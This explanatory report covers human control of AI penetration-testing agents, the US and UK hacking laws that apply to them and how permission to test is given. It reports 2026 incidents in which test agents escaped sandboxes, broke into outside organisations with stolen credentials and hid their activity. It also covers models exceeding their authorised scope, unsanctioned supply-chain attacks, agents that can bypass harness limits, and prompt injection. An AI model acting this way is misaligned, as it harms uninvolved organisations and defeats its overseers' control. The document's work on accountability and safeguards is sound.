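# Human decisions in AI security testing: authorisation, exploit execution, new findings and disclosure

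## Security testing and the four decisions at issue

Security testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Until recently, people did nearly all of the skilled work. Programs that run on large language models can now do much of it. They read code, find flaws in it and break into networks with little or no help. People still usually make four decisions themselves: whether anyone may test a given system, whether to run an attack on it, whether a newly found flaw is real and serious, and whom to tell about the flaw and when.

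A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. An *exploit* is a program or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit takes further work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gives the example of a buffer overflow, where a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. Someone who spots the faulty line of code has discovered a vulnerability. To exploit it, they must still work out which input corrupts the memory in a way that crashes the program or runs code of their choosing. An attacker needs both skills, but a tester can often stop at a *proof of concept*, the smallest demonstration that the vulnerability is real. A vulnerability that the software's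 makers do not yet know about is called a *zero-day*.

In a *penetration test*, someone explores a system, traditionally by hand, and breaks in through the flaws they find. This shows the owner which weaknesses would let an intruder in and how far they could get. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) contrasts this with vulnerability assessment, which is usually automated and does not exploit the flaws it finds.

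### One test, from contract to report

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an outsider could reach its patient records. It hires a testing firm, and they sign a contract before testing starts. The contract sets the *rules of engagement*, the written terms of the test. These include the *scope* (the systems, methods and times that the permission covers), what the testers must not do, whom they call if something breaks, and when they must stop. Signing the contract is the first of the four decisions, **authorisation**. This decision can come up again during the test, because the hospital's booking website may run on a cloud company's machines, and the hospital cannot give permission to test machines it does not own.

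The technical work then follows a fairly standard course, which *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides into reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation, lateral movement and reporting. At the hospital, the testers first map which machines can be reached from outside and what software they run. They find that the appointments server runs an old version with a known hole, but they have not yet tried to exploit it.

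The second decision, **execution**, is whether to run the exploit on a server that patients and nurses are using. The exploit may work cleanly or take down the appointments system. The testers might ring their contact, wait until night, or settle for a proof of concept. If they run the exploit, they then try to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation) and to move from machine to machine towards the records (lateral movement). At each machine, they must decide again whether to run an exploit.

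During the test, one of the testers notices the appointments program behaving oddly, in a way that no public list of flaws describes. Somebody now has to **judge a new finding** by deciding whether it is a flaw, whether it works outside the tester's own setup, and how much damage it could do. Testers call this checking and ranking *triage*.

The last decision is **disclosure**. The hospital gets its report, but the new flaw is in a product that many other clinics may use, and the company or unpaid volunteer who maintains that product never signed the contract. The usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The tester must still decide how long to give the maintainer, how much to tell the hospital in the meantime, and what to do if the maintainer doesn't reply.

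### Agents, harnesses and the person's place

An *agent* is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness* (or scaffold), turns that text into commands, applies limits and keeps records.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such harness, the autonomous version of PentestGPT. A supervisor model reads a summary of the test so far and proposes one task, such as trying a password on a given service. A controller, which is ordinary code with no model in it, checks the proposal and passes it to a second model, which carries it out. The controller accepts a finding only if the evidence is an exact excerpt of real output from a tool, so a model's claim that it got in is not enough. The controller also enforces the scope. An *approval gate*, a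 point at which the harness blocks an action until a named person allows it, likewise relies on ordinary code rather than a model.

With a *human in the loop*, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a *human on the loop*, it acts while a person watches and can stop it. In a third arrangement, nobody watches the agent, and a person reads the results afterwards. These labels can mislead. People in the field describe the older version of PentestGPT as a human-in-the-loop system because a person typed every command. But in the trials that Lovelace and colleagues ran, the model made the decisions, and the operator typed the commands without ever choosing an action, correcting the model or changing the plan.

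Even a real power to refuse an action does not prevent deliberate misuse. Happe and colleagues call the human in the loop a safety measure rather than a security measure, because it helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidental harm, but a criminal will simply approve the attack. The argument for human decisions is therefore about how honest testers should work.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

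AI models can now find new vulnerabilities as well as rediscover known ones. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity. Epoch AI reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices while an outside firm was testing it. In its June review, Epoch AI judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher" at discovery. It added that earlier models were already very good at discovery, and that the clearer improvement was in building exploits, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

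Taking over a network is a different task from finding a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent must break through from end to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. A fair objection is that the network was small and weakly defended, and that its builders had deliberately included a way through.

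That reply became much weaker on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. Both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, using paths the designers had not intended. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

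Three conditions limit what the Zero Energy result shows. AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public versions carry. According to Thesis9, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because it means the result cannot show how the model would perform against an alert defence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at long attack scenarios, succeeding in 59% of attempts against 27%, but hardly better at evasion, where the scores were 52% and 51%.

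AISI tracks how fast AI cyber capability is advancing by estimating each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Under a fixed computing budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Soon afterwards, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models had exceeded that trend. One of them, Mythos Preview, succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so the tasks were too short to measure its time horizon.

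### How agents differ from earlier tools

Testers have used automatic tools for decades. Nessus scans machines for known weaknesses, and Metasploit delivers ready-made exploits. Testers can list in advance what such tools will do and use settings to limit where they do it, and the skill needed to run them limits who uses them. Happe and colleagues argue that agents loosen all of these limits.

A scanner gives much the same output each time it runs, while an agent may take different steps each time, and the reasons it gives for them may be made up afterwards. Users can also replace the model inside the agent, so a tool that a hospital approved in spring may be far more capable by autumn, under the same name and without the toolmaker having changed any code.

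An agent's possible impact is also open-ended. Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw in one product can warn the vendor and withhold the code until a fix is out. An agent can be used against many products, so its developer has no single flaw to report and no particular vendor to warn. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a web page under test might contain an instruction to attack a different website. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

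Professional testers used to spend years in training, where they learned the ethics of the trade along with its techniques. Someone who can type a request to an AI model can now skip both. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can still screen customers, and Anthropic's restrictions interrupted some of the early trials by Lovelace and colleagues until the team obtained approved access. But anyone can download an *open-weight* model and remove its safeguards. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures how long screening can delay public access to a given level of capability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a downloadable model matched, on three new ranges, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman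 and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight GLM 5.3 study Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. It built working exploits for six releases, at a cost of only about $1,000 each.

Happe and colleagues concede that none of this is new on its own. Fuzzers, which feed malformed input to a program until something breaks, are unpredictable in what they find, but they only produce a list, which does nothing by itself. A network scanner can crash delicate equipment in a power plant, but few people have the access to run one there. Metasploit made exploits available to many more people, but only from a fixed catalogue. In each case, one limit failed and the others compensated for it. Happe and colleagues argue that with agents all three fail together, leaving nothing to compensate.

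This argument is conceptual, not backed by measurements, and may be a little too strong. A harness that refuses every address outside the scope limits the impact however erratically the model behaves, but only while the model cannot get around the harness. Happe and colleagues themselves describe how a newer model placed in an old harness might do so.

### Two kinds of reason

Some reasons for leaving the four decisions to people depend on models' weaknesses, such as the risk that an agent may stray from its target, crash a server or report a flaw that does not exist. These reasons weaken as models improve, sometimes quickly. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* repeats OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. An owner who trusted the 0% figure would have much less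 reason to have a person review every command.

But more skilled models are not necessarily more restrained. In September, AISI found that the same GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on. A reason of this kind weakens only when models improve at the specific thing it concerns.

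Other reasons rest on who may consent, who answers for harm and who is trusted. The hospital may permit an attack on its machines because it owns them, and an AI agent does not acquire that right by being capable. On responsibility, Happe and colleagues borrow from the law of principal and agent, under which a person who delegates a task remains responsible for its foreseeable results. They conclude that the user can never pass responsibility on entirely to the model's provider or the toolmaker.

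One way to sort the reasons is to ask which would still hold if the agent made no mistakes. Nearly all of those for authorisation would, but few of those for judging a new finding would, because whether a flaw is real is a matter of fact, though its seriousness depends partly on what the owner has to lose. For exploit execution, only some would hold. The chance that an exploit crashes the appointments server depends on skill, but the people who would bear the loss have the best claim to decide whether a 1% chance is acceptable.

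Disclosure is the hardest of the four decisions to assign to either a human or an AI agent. Maintainers come to trust a finder through a record of accurate reports, and an agent could build one. But they also want someone who can promise to keep a vulnerability private for ninety days and be held to that promise.

Even a reason that passes the test does not require a person to approve every step. The hospital can sign once for a year of nightly security tests, and each test then has the hospital's consent, even if nobody is awake to approve it. The reason determines who must decide, but how often they must decide and how closely they must watch still depend on how well the agent behaves.

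## Who is legally answerable when an AI agent enters a system

Without the hospital's signature on a testing contract, the testers would be committing a crime. Most countries make it an offence to enter a computer system without permission, and the offence usually depends on what the intruder knew and intended. Legislators wrote these laws for human intruders. If an AI agent enters a system that nobody told it to enter, the owner has suffered an intrusion, but there may be no person who intended it.

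### The offence in the United States

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Under its most general provision, a person commits an offence if they obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet.

Access, meaning getting into the system, used to be the easy part to prove, because somebody had typed the commands or written the program that got in.

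People can lack authorisation because they have no permission to use a computer or because they go beyond the permission they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as going beyond one's permission. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His department forbade such searches, but the Court held that he had not broken the CFAA because his login gave him access to the database. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, people exceed their access when they reach parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use an open part for an improper purpose. If the hospital gives a tester a receptionist's login, and the tester reads appointment notes that the contract put off limits, the tester has probably broken the contract but not the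 CFAA. Breaking out of that account into the payroll files could breach both.

The CFAA's intent requirement is hard to apply to AI agents because the person must have meant to access the computer. Under some of the Act's damage provisions, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway) can be enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program took down parts of the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted him under the CFAA although he had not meant to cause disruption. The appeal court reasoned that he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and that prosecutors did not have to show he meant to harm them. By contrast, an AI company whose agent escapes from a test has usually not intended the access or the harm.

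Victims can also sue under the CFAA, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. A civil claim is easier to prove than a crime, but the claimant still has to show intentional access.

### The offence in the United Kingdom

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person has no right to control it and lacks the consent of someone who does. The prosecution does not have to prove that the attempt succeeded or caused damage.

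The phrase "causing a computer to perform any function" suits agents better than the American word "access". Someone who starts an agent has caused a computer to do something, so a British court would have less reason to ask whether the person or the program got in. The intent also need not concern any particular computer, so a person who sends an agent to break into whatever it can find has the necessary intent.

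But the offence still requires knowledge, and a tester who honestly believes that the agent will stay on the hospital's machines does not know of any unauthorised access. Section 3 of the Act, which covers impairing a computer, extends to people who are merely reckless about the impairment, but they too must know that what they are doing is unauthorised. Carelessness about where an agent goes is therefore hard to prosecute as the basic hacking offence in both the UK and the US.

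### Research without a contract

Many people who look for flaws have no contract with anyone, and in the United States they rely partly on prosecutors choosing not to charge them. Under the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy named after the statute, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. When the department announced the policy in May 2022, it described this instruction to prosecutors as the first of its kind.

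Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. As evidence, they can use warnings the defendant received or technical barriers, even ones that failed. They will not charge someone merely for breaking a public website's terms of service. If the owner sends a clear demand to stop, permission ends once the person receives and understands it.

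The policy gives researchers no enforceable rights. It also leaves civil claims unaffected, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, so the system's owner can still sue. The requirement that research be designed to avoid harm matters more when an agent does the work. A researcher who runs an unattended agent against a stranger's live server, with no limits on what it may do, will struggle to meet that requirement.

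The department's published policy is still dated May 2022. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that the president ordered the department in June 2026 to prioritise cases in which people use AI agents to access data unlawfully. That order concerns deliberate misuse and does little to clarify the legal position of a careful tester whose agent exceeds its authorisation. Britain's 1990 Act contained no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at adding one.

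### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Companies can be defendants because the law treats them as persons. Courts and legislatures that have considered AI systems have treated them as objects, like cars or dogs, and attributed their actions to a person. Some legal scholars would give AI systems legal personhood so that victims could sue them directly. But an agent has no money to pay damages and cannot be imprisoned, so a judgment against it would be worth little unless the law also required someone to provide the money.

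The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerned Comet, a Perplexity browser with an assistant that can, for example, find a product on Amazon when the user asks. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

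Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label traffic from Comet's assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case went on.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges reasoned that this word means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, because the user's browser communicated with it. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of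 the accused. They worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary users of AI browsers into criminals.

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its claims under the CFAA and a similar California law, and it sent the case back for further proceedings. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence), and it noted that Amazon could still bind its users through terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a software provider that does enough for its users might cross some "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the party accessing the system.

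By contrast, penetration-testing agents usually run in a harness on the testing firm's own machines, which connect directly to the target. Ropes & Gray warn that this design may lead to a different result. The testing firm could hardly argue that somebody else's browser accessed the target, and it would be unwise to rely on *Amazon v. Perplexity*. An AI company that tests its own model is in an even weaker position, because it is both the toolmaker and the user. Under the court's reasoning, the access would be the company's own, which leaves intent as its main defence.

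### From the agent back to a person

In the hospital case, the responsible party could be the operator who starts and supervises the agent, the testing firm that employs the operator, the developer of the model or harness, or the hospital as client.

Criminal intent is the narrowest basis for liability. It covers whoever ordered the intrusion and anyone who knowingly joined in. If a hospital manager quietly asks the tester to look inside a competitor's network, both risk criminal liability. So does a developer that built the tool for crime. Recklessness adds liability only for the consequences of an intrusion, for example when a tester deliberately enters a forbidden server and crashes it while ignoring an obvious risk.

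Many more people can be liable in negligence, which does not require anyone to have wanted the agent to get in. A victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. For example, the operator may have left the scope filter off, the developer may have known that its model went out of scope and told nobody, or the hospital may have handed over a list of addresses that included someone else's server. Negligence claims are often weak on damage, because many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss and an organisation whose files an agent has copied may be unable to show much other harm.

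The term "AI agent" is misleading because in law an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, who answers for what the agent does within that role. The *Restatement of Agency*, a standard American summary of the subject, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Agency law therefore applies more readily to the relationship between the operator and the testing firm than to the one between the software and the operator. An employer usually pays for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer was careful, but a client usually does not pay for an independent contractor's negligence unless it ordered the wrongful act or chose the contractor carelessly. Contracts and insurance can move the cost between the parties, but they cannot remove the claim of an outsider who never signed the contract.

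### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that the system used stolen credentials and sought information it needed for a task. Happe and colleagues describe the task as a security exercise and the intrusion as cheating, because the agent tried to obtain the solution instead of working it out. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports statements at a later Senate hearing that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had tried to hide their activity.

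Anthropic then checked its past tests and found that its models had hacked into three other organisations. Techdirt reports that some of the prompts had told the models that everything around them was a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. Meta disclosed that a model had reached the internet through a "misconfiguration" and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. By the end of September, the list of affected systems included government websites, among them an Australian health portal.

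Judging by the public accounts, nobody at these companies told an agent to attack the organisations it entered, whereas in ordinary hacking someone chooses a victim. That does not make the companies blameless. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the fault lay partly in how people had set up the tests, and negligence law exists to deal with that sort of mistake. The victims had not agreed to any testing.

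### What investigators and legislators did

By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who created models to commit crimes, and should not punish people who made something lawful that a criminal later altered. His statement did not cover this case, in which a lawful maker's own unaltered model did the damage. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that his department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law. Mills reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 30 September, and that no criminal charges had followed by 13 October.

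A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the attacks on the day of Bonta's inquiry. Its Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, had already begun his own congressional investigation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, while Democrats wanted compulsory safety standards. The White House had taken a lighter approach the day before, when AI executives signed a commitment to safety values that President Trump called "morally binding".

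Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that the senators had introduced it, though Mills, twelve days later, wrote in one place that they had introduced it and in another that they had announced it. The bill would amend the CFAA to create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

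- **Operators** would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agent could do.

The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could prosecute both groups, including for conspiracy and attempts.

Liability will depend heavily on the bill's exact wording. In Mills' summary, an operator seems to need only to have run the agent knowingly to be liable. In 葉's summary, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, so anyone who did not expect the damage would not be liable. Recklessness is a state of mind, so a court would also have to decide what it means for software to be reckless. Before the bill came out, Hawley had spoken of holding developers liable for "reckless" design. The bill's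 standard for them, "reason to know", is broader and closer to ordinary negligence, and it carries possible prison sentences.

Two other proposals would work differently. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a House bill that would set security standards for companies (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

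### Whether the existing law is enough

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both hold AI companies to account. Judges have extended the common law to new machines for centuries, and he sees no reason for them to stop with AI. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar point to the Associated Press using a tiger as an analogy. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even without intending it.

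This position is strong on compensation. Civil courts do not require an intention to break in, and carelessly configuring a test is an ordinary kind of fault. California's AB 316 also stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, though a claimant must still prove the rest of the case. The tiger comparison supports the position less than it seems to. Under the traditional common-law rule, a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does however good the lock was. That is strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and Ohm urged Congress to adopt it for AI developers, which suggests he did not think negligence always sufficed.

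The argument that the law has a gap rests on criminal law. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Bailey also doubted that rewriting the statute would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. At the hearing, Ohm remarked that the published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession included if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing element, a human state of mind, which prosecutors would have to find in a real person.

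Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks one can now be found. Kajunju told Johnson that the first company to suffer such an escape could say it had no idea its model would behave that way, but that after several escapes nobody can say so. This argument supports negligence better than intent. A company that knows agents sometimes escape knows of a risk, but liability under the CFAA depends on whether it intentionally accessed a computer. Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they need to show that the defendant saw a high probability of the fact and took steps to avoid confirming it. An email telling staff not to check whether a test environment was sealed might be enough, but general awareness of past incidents probably would not.

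So the gap in criminal law looks real, at least for companies that were merely careless. Murphy wants to fill it by making executives face the possibility of prison, which would give them a strong reason to seal their test environments properly. But criminal law has usually reserved prison for people with a guilty mind, and a provision that covered OpenAI could also cover a security researcher with a badly configured agent.

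Prosecutors' discretion also makes outcomes hard to predict. Techdirt repeats a suggestion that the Justice Department might have been keener to bring charges if the agents had hit critical infrastructure or come from a Chinese company.

### Delegation and foresight

Happe and colleagues treat responsibility as an ethical question. Their principle is that users are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they delegate, provided that nobody built the model for malicious purposes or hid a backdoor in it, and that the tool contains no secret harmful instructions. A tester who runs a tool sabotaged in one of these ways is closer to being a victim.

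The philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a much wider theory of responsibility for cases where individually harmless actions, such as publishing a model or improving a harness, combine to cause harm. By default, he would hold everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended, though he allows this presumption to be overturned. On this view, the developer and even the academic researcher may share responsibility with the tester who launched the agent.

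Happe and colleagues hesitate to go that far. They imagine a toolmaker who builds the best available safeguards into a testing agent, including one that keeps it within scope. Later, the user swaps in a new model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the new model bypasses the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. The toolmaker contributed to the harm, but blaming them would mean judging a past decision by knowledge that did not exist when they made it. Happe and colleagues think this weakens the case for blame.

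The argument holds, but cases like the example are now rarer. Since the intrusions of 2026, toolmakers can predict that someone will put a stronger model into their harness and that it may get round the limits, even if they cannot predict how. A careful toolmaker can state which model versions it has tested and make the harness refuse the rest. A user who overrides the refusal takes on most of the responsibility.

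If every party is liable only for harm it could have foreseen, the victim of an unforeseeable accident bears the loss. This is the practical argument for strict liability, which can require the party best able to prevent or insure against such accidents to pay, even if that party did nothing wrong.

### One intrusion in three versions

Suppose the hospital sends blood samples to an outside laboratory, and their networks are connected. The contract covers only the hospital's machines. During the test, the agent uses the connection to enter the laboratory's server and copies patient records. Who is legally answerable depends heavily on what happened beforehand.

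**The tester ordered the intrusion.** Curious about the connection, the tester told the agent to follow it, knowing where it led. This is ordinary hacking under both the American and the British statute. The testing firm may be liable through its employee, but the hospital only if someone there asked for the intrusion or knowingly helped. Neither the tester nor the hospital can consent on the laboratory's behalf, so a recorded approval grants no permission and counts against whoever gave it by proving intent. The exception is when the approval screen listed the server as the hospital's and the tester believed it. The record is then good evidence that the tester did not know the access was unauthorised.

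**The firm could have foreseen the intrusion and did nothing to prevent it.** In two earlier tests, the agent had tried to reach addresses outside the scope. The team leader read the logs and approved another overnight run without adding a block. Nobody intended the agent to enter the laboratory's server, so a charge of unauthorised access would probably fail. The laboratory has a good negligence claim against the firm if it can show a loss that the court will compensate. It perhaps also has one against the developer, if the developer knew the agent tended to do this and did not disclose it. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, the firm might also face criminal charges.

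Here the recorded approval shows who made the decision and what that person knew, and with the earlier warnings attached, it is damaging evidence. The firm would gain little by keeping no record, because a court would ask what a careful tester would have done, and having no record would look careless. The case is more awkward if the agent did stop at the connection and ask, and the tester clicked "approve" out of habit without reading. A prosecutor could then make negligence look like intent by presenting the click as an order to enter the laboratory's server, and the tester would have to argue that they did not know what they were approving.

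A negligence claim against a firm is weak when nobody could have foreseen that its agent would enter an outside system. Suppose the firm had blocked every outside address, tested the block with the model it was using, and assigned someone to keep watch. Overnight, the model's provider replaced the model without notice, and the new version got past the block by a method nobody had seen before. The firm showed neither intent nor recklessness. The provider may have more to explain because it made the unannounced change.

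Nobody approved the crossing itself, because the agent never stopped to ask. The relevant approval is the one given at the start of the test, if it records the scope, the model version and the checks on the block. That record is evidence that the firm took care and that the model changed afterwards. Under strict liability, it would not spare the responsible party from paying the laboratory, though it might help the firm recover the money from the provider. The record also does not protect the firm if it runs the new model behind the same block again after learning what that model can do, because the result is then foreseeable.

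## How permission to test is given and enforced

The approval at the start of a test protects the tester only if the person who gave it had the right to give it. This is easy to check when the client owns every machine to be tested. But a hospital, like most organisations, also relies on many machines that belong to someone else.

### Who may sign, for what and for how long

Two documents written before AI agents existed describe what a valid permission contains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, in 2008. Experienced testers wrote the second, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which covers permission in its chapter *Pre-engagement Interactions*.

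Whoever signs the permission to test must control the systems and be able to commit the organisation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, divides this responsibility among several people. Under GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), the system's owner, its security officer, the head of the test team and the testers all sign the rules of engagement. A central security office then approves the rules, and specific members of the team receive permission. Individual permission also suits AI agents because it belongs to the person running the agent, so a colleague who wants to run the same agent needs separate permission.

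NIST makes outside testers responsible for ensuring that the client has granted proper authority. They must also keep a signed copy of the plan with every update. To depart from the plan, they need permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or the person in command. An IT manager's casual request to test payroll as well therefore does not extend what they are allowed to test.

The permission should list the target systems by address, and NIST also calls for a list of systems that the testers must leave alone. Some clients would rather give only their name and let the testers find the machines, as a real attacker would. PTES advises testers to resist this and to check that the client owns each target, including the mail server, the firewall and the hardware that hosts the website.

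A permission also needs start and end dates. When it lasts a long time, the list of targets goes out of date before the permission expires. XBOW, which sells autonomous tests, warns in *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) that new features and outside connections keep changing what a continuous test can reach. An address that the hospital rents from a cloud company in January may belong to another customer by June. Somebody at the hospital has to keep checking the list, even if the contract runs for a year.

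### Machines the client uses but does not own

Clients can give permission for themselves, but "they do not speak for their third party providers" (PTES). If a cloud company hosts the booking website, PTES says that company should grant permission and name a security contact, in case the testers find a flaw that affects its other customers. Some cloud companies publish standing rules for such tests, and testers have to read the current version. NIST similarly expects the owner of an outside network to consent in writing, and takes much the same approach to systems that several organisations share.

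In some cases, GSA requires only notice, not consent. Before signing, the system's owner must notify the cloud company, the internet provider and the owners of other systems on the same platform. But testers may not follow connections into outside organisations until those organisations agree. The difference makes sense because testing would harm other systems on the platform only if something went wrong, whereas a tester who follows a connection into another organisation is attacking it on purpose.

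The servers may also be in another country with different laws. PTES warns individual testers not to assume that their firm's lawyers have checked those laws, because the tester will be held responsible for any offence.

### The rules of engagement

PTES separates the scope, which sets out what to test, from the rules of engagement, which set out how. NIST combines the two and also uses the rules to permit actions that the organisation's own policies normally forbid, such as breaking into a server. The table lists the main items in the two documents and what each needs when an agent does the testing.

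| Item | What the parties agree | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Addresses and names of systems in scope, and a list of exclusions | A version of both lists that the harness can read |
| Methods | Permitted kinds of attack and tools, and forbidden actions such as changing files | A default answer for methods that nobody thought to list |
| Hours | Dates and times of day | A limit on speed, since an agent can send a week's worth of human traffic in an hour |
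| Origin | The addresses the testers will attack from, so that defenders can recognise them | Fixed addresses, even if the agent runs on rented machines |
| Contacts | People on both sides whom the others can reach day and night | Someone awake who can stop the agent |
| Incidents | What counts as an incident, who stops the test and who may restart it | Conditions under which the harness stops by itself |
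| Secrecy | Whether security staff and police know about the test, and what happens if they detect it | A quick way to confirm whether suspicious traffic came from the agent |
| Data | How testers store, send and delete what they find | Limits on what reaches the model's provider |
| Progress | How often the testers report, and to whom | Summaries short enough for a person to read |

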